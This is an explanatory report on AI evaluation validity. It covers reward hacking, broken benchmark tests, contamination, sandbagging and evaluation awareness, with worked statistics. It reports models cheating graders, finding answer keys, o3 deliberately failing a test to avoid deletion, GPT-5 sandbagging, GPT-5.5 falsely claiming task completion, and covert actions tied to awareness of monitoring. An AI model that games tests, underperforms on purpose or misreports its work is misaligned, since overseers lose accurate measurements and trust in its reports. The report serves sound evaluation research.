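A hacked pass and an honest pass look the same in a results table, so evaluators have to check what the agent did. OpenAI wants them to review samples of runs in every assessment. The Network also recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs. Reading these is a good way to find missing tools and misunderstood instructions, but a successful hack counts as a pass, so reviewers need to read passing runs too.

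*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, offers more specific advice on which transcripts to choose. It suggests reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read them all, so evaluators also use automated scanners, the simplest of which search for keywords. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using terms such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed many because models phrased their refusals in different ways. Searching for "hack" to find reward hacking has the same weakness.

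CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used language models to review transcripts for cheating. Each model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and did not count. It named any cheating it found, cited the relevant messages and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Three different models reviewed each transcript, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

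CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and tightened the criteria after people read the flagged cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that the reviewers were considerably more reliable when given the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating, because puzzle designers hide the answers in so many different ways.

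The Network wants evaluators to check scanners against human labels, just as they check automatic scores. The sample has to be representative, not just the transcripts that the scanner flagged. If 1,000 transcripts contain 20 hacks and a scanner flags 30 transcripts, 15 of them correctly, people who read only those 30 will find the 15 false alarms but not the five hacks that the scanner missed. If they also read 100 of the other 970 transcripts at random, they still have a 58 per cent chance of seeing none of the five.

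To estimate more directly how much its scanner missed, AISI ran it on cheating cases that people had already identified and counted how many it failed to detect. This gives a useful estimate from relatively little reading, but it may understate how often the scanner misses new kinds of cheating, which are not among those cases.

AISI found that asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable, though it would take less effort. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reasoning traces were not sufficient either, because models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

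According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. A full evaluation, including this work, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### What a clean sample can establish

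Many evaluators will read only a sample. If a report states that the reviewers found no reward hacking, the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the sample and how the evaluator chose it.

Let *p* be the true share of hacked runs. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts, the chance that none of them contains a hack is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent:

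(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a sample of 100 transcripts contains no hacking, the true hacking rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For larger samples with no hacking, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts.

A random sample of 100 CVE-Bench runs would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one successful hack, enough to expose the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, where the rate of grader gaming is 0.2 per cent, a sample of the same size would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a case. To rule out a rate that low, a reviewer would need to read about 1,500 transcripts and find no grader gaming in any of them.

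The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every hack. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the true rate could be almost 6 per cent even after a review of 100 transcripts finds none. Some hacks are easy to miss, such as a few lines of code that handle exactly the cases in the hidden tests.

Evaluators can learn more from the same effort by sampling only passes, since a failed hack does not raise the score. If a random sample of 100 passes contains no hacks, the upper limit on the share of false passes is about 3 per cent. If the model passed half of its runs, successful hacks then make up at most about 1.5 per cent of all runs. Reviewing the most suspicious transcripts, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, will usually find more hacks, but the 3 per cent limit applies only to random samples. A careful evaluator will do both and report the results separately.

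### How to score a hacked run

Reviewers must decide how to treat the reward hacks they find, and that decision can change an evaluation's result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, at 50 per cent reliability, at about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the reward-hacked successes and METR revised the results.

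Evaluators can treat a hacked run in three simple ways. The table shows the success rate each treatment gives for a hypothetical set of 100 runs with 50 clean successes, 20 hacked successes and 30 failures. It also shows the estimates that METR (2026) published for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same three treatments, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Treatment of hacked runs | Success rate in the example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
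|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50 / 100 = 50% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 70 / 100 = 70% | Over 270 hours |

Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Let *q* be the share of the 20 hacked runs in which it would have succeeded honestly. Its honest success rate is then (50 + 20*q*) / 100. Counting hacks as failures sets *q* to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Discarding them assumes the model would have succeeded as often on these runs as on the other 80, which makes *q* 50/80, or 0.625.

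In practice, *q* is probably lower than that, because a model has more reason to look for a shortcut when it cannot solve the task. The honest rate in the example would then be between 50 and 62.5 per cent. But this is only a guess, and a model may also take a shortcut on an easy task because it is quicker. The best way to find out is to close the loophole and run the task again.

METR counts hacks as failures by default. This suits a claim that a model has at least a certain ability, because it gives no credit for unproven skill. An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should give more weight to the higher scores that result when hacks aren't counted as failures, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it legitimately.

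The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are much further apart than the three percentages because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. If the model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of METR's tasks, and the estimate is an extrapolation. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

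Discarding the hacked runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

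METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR notes that the wording of the harness's prompts and the task instructions can influence how much a model cheats.

CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard the affected runs if violations are rare, but that the scoring system should detect violations and mark them as failures if they are common. If one run in 100 is hacked and 50 others are clean successes, the success rate is 50 per cent when the hacked run counts as a failure, 50.5 per cent when it is discarded and 51 per cent when it counts as a success, so the choice hardly matters.

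Any of these rules requires agreement on what counts as a hack. CAISI found that its own instructions were unclear. It had not told models that searching online for Cybench answers was forbidden, and on CVE-Bench it had banned looking up any additional information, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten the instructions and now tells models that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from its scanner.

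OpenAI asks evaluators to report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. The simplest way to meet the last request is to publish the score under all three treatments, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI's audits of two well-known coding benchmarks provide some of the best evidence on broken tasks. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects without seeing the tests used to grade its fixes. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with flaws.

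OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

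One task is to change how a program called pylint draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the task description. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check whether it works.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If all the other tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room left to measure real progress.

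An audit of tasks that a model often failed will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient produce passes. OpenAI's estimate of the flaws is therefore incomplete, and the lenient tests it misses would tend to inflate scores.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Nobody reports a similar human review of the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

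The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro distort scores in both directions. Some tests are too strict, and some prompts leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour, which lowers scores. Other tests raise scores because they check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

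The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the top score. At least 10 points must then have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses, memorised answers or shortcuts. Broken tasks may also help explain why larger token budgets raised SWE-Bench Pro scores so little in McFadyen and colleagues' study, since extra tokens cannot help a model pass a test that rejects correct answers.

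OpenAI ran this audit itself and chose the criteria for calling a task broken, and its models compete on the benchmark. But the audit led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which is some reason to take the result seriously. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for a different reason, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

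A scorer can also distort results when the task is sound. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A scoring bug in METR's tasks led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict limits on acceptable answers in the CORE-Bench benchmark led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

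When evaluators find a fault, the Network wants them to record it, decide whether to rerun the affected part of the evaluation, and note any correction. It also recommends numbering versions of an evaluation so that readers can tell which one produced a score. Evaluators should correct faults for every model they compare. If they check only the tasks that a new model failed and fix the faulty ones, its score can only rise, while older models' scores stay the same.

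### Memorised answers and private tasks

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software, where the developers had introduced it. Contamination can therefore hide a broken task, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a model that had not seen it would fail.

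OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and was given 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail appeared in each answer. Another judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5's questions had given the answer away.

All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

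Evaluators can use this method to show that a model has seen a task, but not to measure how much the exposure raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gave no figure for the whole benchmark. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since a model may benefit from something it saw in training without being able to recite it.

The playbook therefore asks evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible and to test whether models can reproduce details of a task before they solve it. The Network similarly suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. NIST has started a programme to test models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with models that process images as well as text.

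Evaluators have to send private tasks to the company that runs the model, so the tasks may not stay private. When METR tests open models, it uses only providers that promise not to retain its data. Keeping tasks private also does not prevent grader gaming. The highest cheating rate in CAISI's study was on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks.

Evaluators need a different remedy when agents can find answers during the test. CAISI cites work in which Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15 per cent. But blocking the internet is not always enough. CAISI once found that it had left the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that agents could open, and other evaluators have left the fix in a project's version history.

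Restricting internet access too much can make a score too low, because real programmers and hackers look things up. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its cyber tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

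## What sandbagging is, and how it differs from refusal and evaluation awareness

A score can also be too low because the model did badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. An evaluator who misses it may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. O'Brien describes a well-known case in *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers in its reasoning, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

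### Three definitions in one playbook

OpenAI's playbook defines sandbagging in three different ways. The list of validity threats near the start describes models that deliberately underperform "when they show awareness of being evaluated". The section on sandbagging instead says that the model underperforms because doing well "would conflict with some objective". The glossary defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance in an evaluation in a way that undermines the result, and mentions neither awareness nor motive.

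The o3 case fits all three definitions reasonably well, but other cases fit only one or two. The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical cases involving the agent that repairs software.

| Case | Shows awareness | Conflicts with an objective | Undermines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads that developers will retrain high scorers. It botches its repairs and never mentions a test. | No | Yes | Yes |
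| The agent remarks that this is a test and announces that it will submit wrong repairs to avoid retraining. | Yes | Yes | Not if the evaluator discards those runs |
| The agent botches repairs for a paying customer whose business it objects to. | No | Yes | No, because there is no evaluation |
| The developer trains the agent to fail at hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password. | No | Only if the developer's objective counts | Yes |

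The first case matters most in practice, because an evaluator who took the definition of evaluation awareness literally would search for runs in which the model mentions a test and would miss a model that doesn't mention it.

The definition based on motive is hard to apply because motives are hard to see. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) published transcripts in which a version of o3 sandbagged, but they note that its reasoning does not make clear why. The glossary definition is the most useful for a report because it doesn't depend on what the model writes or why it acted.

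Researchers often use a wider definition that also covers developers who make a model underperform. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers that a model could lower its performance on dangerous-capability tests either because humans instructed it to or because it chose to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might choose to underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A developer might want a low score because a high one would oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

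The wider definition changes what an evaluator has to check. In the password case, the model can underperform without a motive and without knowing that anyone is testing it, so its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious. The evaluator would have to ask how the developer trained the model and whether customers will get the version being tested.

### Five explanations for one low score

Suppose an evaluator asks the agent to exploit the faults in 100 programs instead of repairing them, and the agent succeeds on 20. The 80 failures may have different causes. The agent may be a poor hacker, the evaluator may have done too little to elicit its abilities, some tasks may be broken, and the agent may have refused or sandbagged.

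| Possible causes | What would separate them | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Inability or weak elicitation | A better harness or a larger budget raises the score | If the score does not move, some untried setup might still raise it |
| Inability or broken task | A human expert solves the task as written and passes the same checks | Few experts can do the hardest tasks |
| Inability or refusal | The transcript shows that the model declined | A model may refuse a task that it also could not do |
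| Inability or sandbagging | The score rises when the model has no reason to do badly | A model that fails consistently and never mentions a plan looks incapable |
| Weak elicitation or broken task | The evaluator changes the harness and the task separately, and sees which change helps | A missing tool can count as either |
| Weak elicitation or refusal | The model declines instead of trying and failing | Rewording a request is a form of elicitation, and it can also remove a refusal |
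| Weak elicitation or sandbagging | More tokens and tools help a willing model | A better prompt may also persuade an unwilling one, so a higher score fits both |
| Broken task or refusal | An engineer checks whether the obstacle that the model reports is real | The model may refuse before it reaches the fault in the task |
| Broken task or sandbagging | An expert finds that the rejected work was correct | If the task is unsolvable, nobody can tell from it whether the model tried |
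| Refusal or sandbagging | A refusal is open, while a sandbagging model presents poor work as its best | A deliberately vague answer fits both |

Inability and sandbagging are the hardest pair to tell apart. Sandbagging by o3 was detectable because its reasoning trace contained the correct answers. An evaluator who saw only its final answers would have concluded that it was weak at chemistry.

Whether a refusal counts as sandbagging depends partly on the definition. If an agent has learned to avoid causing harm, writing a good exploit conflicts with one of its objectives, so even a polite refusal could count as sandbagging under the definition based on motive. OpenAI clearly does not intend this, because it lists refusals as a separate threat. Concealment is the natural way to distinguish the two. An agent that declines to write an exploit lets the evaluator know that the result is missing,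 whereas an agent that submits broken code and claims it works gives the evaluator a false result. None of OpenAI's three definitions mentions concealment, so evaluators should state how they distinguish sandbagging from refusal.

### How to count refusals

Whether a refusal threatens an evaluation's validity depends on the claim being tested. In a capability test, a refusal is closer to missing data, because the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have done the task. When the evaluator is testing safeguards, whether the model refuses is part of the result.

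OpenAI asks that reports explain whether refusals were part of the results and, if so, how many samples they compromised. A sample here is a single attempt at a task. Suppose the agent made one attempt at each of the 100 programs and refused 25 of them, so that it succeeded on 20 and tried and failed on 55. The reader can then work out three success rates:

- 20 / 100 = 20 per cent, if refusals count as failures
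- 20 / 75 = 27 per cent, if the evaluator leaves them out
- 45 / 100 = 45 per cent, if the agent would have succeeded on every task it refused

OpenAI does not choose between these figures. Leaving out refusals, like discarding hacks, assumes that the model would have done as well on the excluded tasks as on the rest. But models tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the others. Someone deciding whether the agent is safe to release should consider the 45 per cent figure, because the test does not rule it out.

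Counting refusals takes some judgement. An agent may complete nine steps of an attack and refuse the tenth, or a filter outside the model may block an answer the model would have given. Dubois and colleagues also found that keyword searches miss many refusals. If the developer can supply a version with reduced safeguards, rerunning the refused tasks on it is better than any rule for counting them.

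### Evaluation awareness, stated and unstated

OpenAI defines evaluation awareness as a model recognising, or appearing to recognise, that it is being evaluated, and possibly changing its behaviour as a result. Awareness is stated when the model writes it down, for example by remarking in its reasoning trace that an invoicing program with exactly one fault looks like a test. It is unstated when the model notices the same clue but doesn't mention it.

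Counting how often a model says it is being tested can give a badly wrong picture of how often it recognises tests. O'Brien cites AISI's tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An evaluator who relied on disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling. O'Brien does not report how often the model mistakes real use for a test. Without that figure, the 80 per cent is hard to interpret, because a model that called everything a test would identify every evaluation correctly.

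Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for unstated awareness directly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic searched a model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test. Anthropic found such signs in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that this internal difference between tests and real use does not show that the model's behaviour differs too.

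Evaluation awareness can be hard to spot even when a model states it in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in o3's reasoning increasingly referred to whoever might be grading or monitoring the model. Discovering this took extensive manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything connected with safety or testing.

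### How awareness grew during training

Evaluation awareness can increase without anyone training for it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published joint work on scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Part of the work examined an experimental stage in the training of o3, before any safety training. This stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and aimed only at capabilities.

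Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during this stage, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The training included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On capability tests, the share of runs with such remarks stayed at zero.

That zero does not mean the model took capability tests at face value. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring, reward or monitoring that the scenario does not mention. An agent that wonders about hidden checks is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test, and later training runs showed the same increase. In one task, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain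 the rise.

Alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the end of this stage and release. On a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model on the log test learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing its metagaming down.

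### Why awareness is neither necessary nor sufficient

In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya analysed, the model is told outright that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. The released o3 sandbagged in 10.8 per cent of samples. It had the same information in the other samples, so evaluation awareness is not sufficient for sandbagging.

Evaluation awareness can also raise a score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported an incident on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like benchmark items, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. This kind of error makes a score too high, while an evaluator looking for sandbagging would have worried that it was too low.

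Models that reason about a test, or metagame, do not usually state a plan to deceive. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, examines OpenAI's figures for a test that tempts models to attack a decoy target. GPT-6 Astra stated that it was behaving well for the sake of the test in only 6.8 per cent of the runs in which it behaved correctly but metagamed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was almost the same. These percentages are minimums, since models may leave such reasoning unstated.

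Sandbagging does not require evaluation awareness either. The agent with the password fails at hacking tasks everywhere. An agent might also decide to hide its hacking skill from everyone, including customers, after reading that companies restrict skilled models. It would do equally badly in tests and in real use, so it would never need to tell them apart.

The incentive seems to matter at least as much as recognizing the evaluation. The test that threatens to block deployment over a high score has a second version, in which a score *below* the threshold blocks it. The model recognizes both versions as evaluations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the two across many measures of awareness and found that reasoning of this kind rose significantly during training only when a high score blocked deployment. A low count of awareness remarks in an ordinary capability test is therefore weak evidence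 about what the model would do if a high score had unwanted consequences.

### What happens when awareness changes

The evidence so far shows awareness and behaviour occurring together, but OpenAI and Apollo also tested whether changing awareness changes behaviour. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. Covert actions, which include sandbagging, are deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. In these experiments, awareness of testing made covert actions rarer, probably because the models suspected they were being tested for them.

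OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn recalls that some of this alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests more often, and that part would disappear in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness may confound the results, but nobody has established how much of the improvement it explains.

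Evaluation awareness can be strong enough to stop an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to the forum post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave this awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, as OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in a study published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models on a test called "Respecting warnings" with comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

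The models stated that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases from real use. But they often misidentified what the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The lower rate makes sense because a warning in a file can look like a planted instruction, and a model trying to pass a test of resistance would ignore it.

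The researchers caution that they could only approximately match test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test could be used to rank models even though its estimates of how often they respect warnings were inaccurate. The study concerns respect for warnings, not sandbagging, but it is a good reason not to assume whether evaluation awareness will raise or lower a score.

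More realistic tests should reduce the problem. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations to a new model before its release, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models take these simulations for tests about as rarely as they take real use for a test. When a task involves tools, however, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Newer models may also detect simulations that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

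### Which claims survive a gap between tests and use

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a way to deal with this. They measure how differently a model behaves in the two settings and restrict the evaluator's claim accordingly, without trying to settle what the model knows.

Let *P*<sub>T</sub> be how often a behaviour occurs in contexts that resemble tests, and *P*<sub>D</sub> how often it occurs, on the same tasks, in contexts that resemble real use. The evaluation differential is

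ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

An average over both settings cannot reveal this differential. On an equal mix of the two, a model that misbehaves in every test and never in real use averages 50 per cent misbehaviour, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second, and averaging more runs would not distinguish them. Most evaluations contain only test-like contexts, so they estimate *P*<sub>T</sub> and give no direct information about *P*<sub>D</sub>.

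Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types by what remains of each after accounting for the differential. The examples here use the hacking agent.

| Type | Example of a claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The agent can exploit this fault | The claim stands for the tested conditions |
| ED-degraded | The agent exploits 20 per cent of such faults in real use | At most a rough range, or a limit on one side |
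| ED-inverted | The agent exploits no more than 30 per cent in real use, though evidence shows that tests hold its score far down | Nothing about real use; the truth may be the opposite |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a note of what evidence is missing |

The inverted type is the most dangerous, and the researchers illustrate it with some arithmetic. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10 per cent. Other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 points, so ED is −20. Then

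*P*<sub>D</sub> = *P*<sub>T</sub> − ED = 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent

The test result seemed to be well below the limit, but the real rate is two and a half times the limit. Sandbagging creates the same mismatch when a model hides a dangerous skill in tests and uses it elsewhere.

A gap in the other direction is less harmful. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models respected warnings less often in the test than in Codex, with a differential between −10.2 and −37.4 points. Because respecting warnings is desirable, the test score is a cautious lower limit for real use of that kind. An evaluator can still claim that the models respect warnings at least as often in Codex as in the test, but not that the two rates are equal.

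The framework has had little testing in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to incidents that developers had already made public, and took no measurements of their own. From the joint work by OpenAI and Apollo, they concluded that evaluation awareness explained at least part of the fall in covert actions. They could not say whether the rate of covert actions in real use was unacceptable, because the published work set no usable limit.

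A bigger difficulty is that many tests have no counterpart in ordinary use. Evaluators can compare a coding test with real coding, but they have no everyday requests for help with a biological weapon to compare with a weapons test. Claims about the most dangerous abilities will therefore often be ED-undetermined, and these are the abilities that a model or developer would have the strongest reason to hide. Developers hold the records of real use that do exist, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that an audit will have little credibility if the developer alone decides what counts as real use.

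### A propensity check inside a capability report

A claim that the agent cannot exploit more than 20 of the 100 programs implicitly assumes that it tried. Whether it tried is a question of propensity, which the playbook leaves unsettled. But OpenAI wants future standards to require reports to explain how evaluators looked for sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how confirmed cases affected the scoring or interpretation.

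A genuine success shows that an agent has the skill, however hard it tried elsewhere. The assumption that it tried its best therefore matters mainly when a low score is meant to reassure, as when a developer cites one to release a model without further safeguards. An evaluator with little time should check those low scores for sandbagging first.

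## What a test for sandbagging can and cannot show

OpenAI gives other evaluators one example of a check for sandbagging, Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, published in April 2026. GPT-5.5 got nearly every question right, even when it had a reason not to. But on one task, about half of the samples included reasoning that the task might be an alignment test, which makes the good scores harder to interpret.

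### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo first gave GPT-5.5 a context indicating that high scores might block its deployment or trigger unlearning, which is further training to remove an ability. On the Strategic Deception Capability Sandbagging task, the model had an incentive to score below 50 per cent.

A low score could also mean that the questions were too hard, so Apollo ran a control condition without the incentive. A model that sandbags should score higher in the control, while a model that lacks the ability should score low in both conditions.

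OpenAI published the results in the GPT-5.5 system card:

| Task | Score in the control | Score with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging QA (question answering), both variants | 100% | 100% |
| Strategic Deception Capability Sandbagging | Not given | 99.6% |

GPT-5.5 could clearly answer these questions, and this incentive did not make it hold back. The result is somewhat informative because other models have failed tests of this kind. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The group's *Scheming research* page, which lists its evaluations, also mentions evidence that a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type.

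The test is much weaker evidence about how GPT-5.5 would behave on hard tasks. A model that scores 100 per cent in the control finds the questions easy, so a wrong answer stands out. Evaluators worry more about tasks such as writing a difficult exploit, where a failure looks natural. A model could answer every easy question correctly and still hold back on those harder tasks.

Sample size also matters, and OpenAI does not report it. If Apollo had run 100 samples of a task and found no sandbagging, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of transcripts. A good result on these tasks also does not mean that the model is honest elsewhere. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

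Overall, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the earlier models it used as baselines. This comparison does not show how large the risk was in those earlier models.

### What the signs of awareness change

On the strategic-deception task, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was in an alignment evaluation in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive. In some of these, the model called the evaluation a sandbagging or deception test. The figure for the control samples was zero. OpenAI's playbook gives the 52 per cent figure without naming the task, so a reader could think it also covers the question-answering tests.

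A model that believes it is being tested for sandbagging has a good reason not to sandbag. The scores might therefore show only that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag when it thinks it is being tested for it.

The published figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Errors made up 0.4 per cent of the answers with the incentive. Suppose every one of them fell in the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of awareness, and that each sample counts equally. The model's accuracy in those samples would still be

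1 − 0.4 / 48 ≈ 99.2 per cent

The model scored about as well on samples where it did not mention being tested, so stated awareness cannot be the whole reason for the good scores. But the model may have recognised the test in some of those samples without writing this down, and the calculation cannot rule that out.

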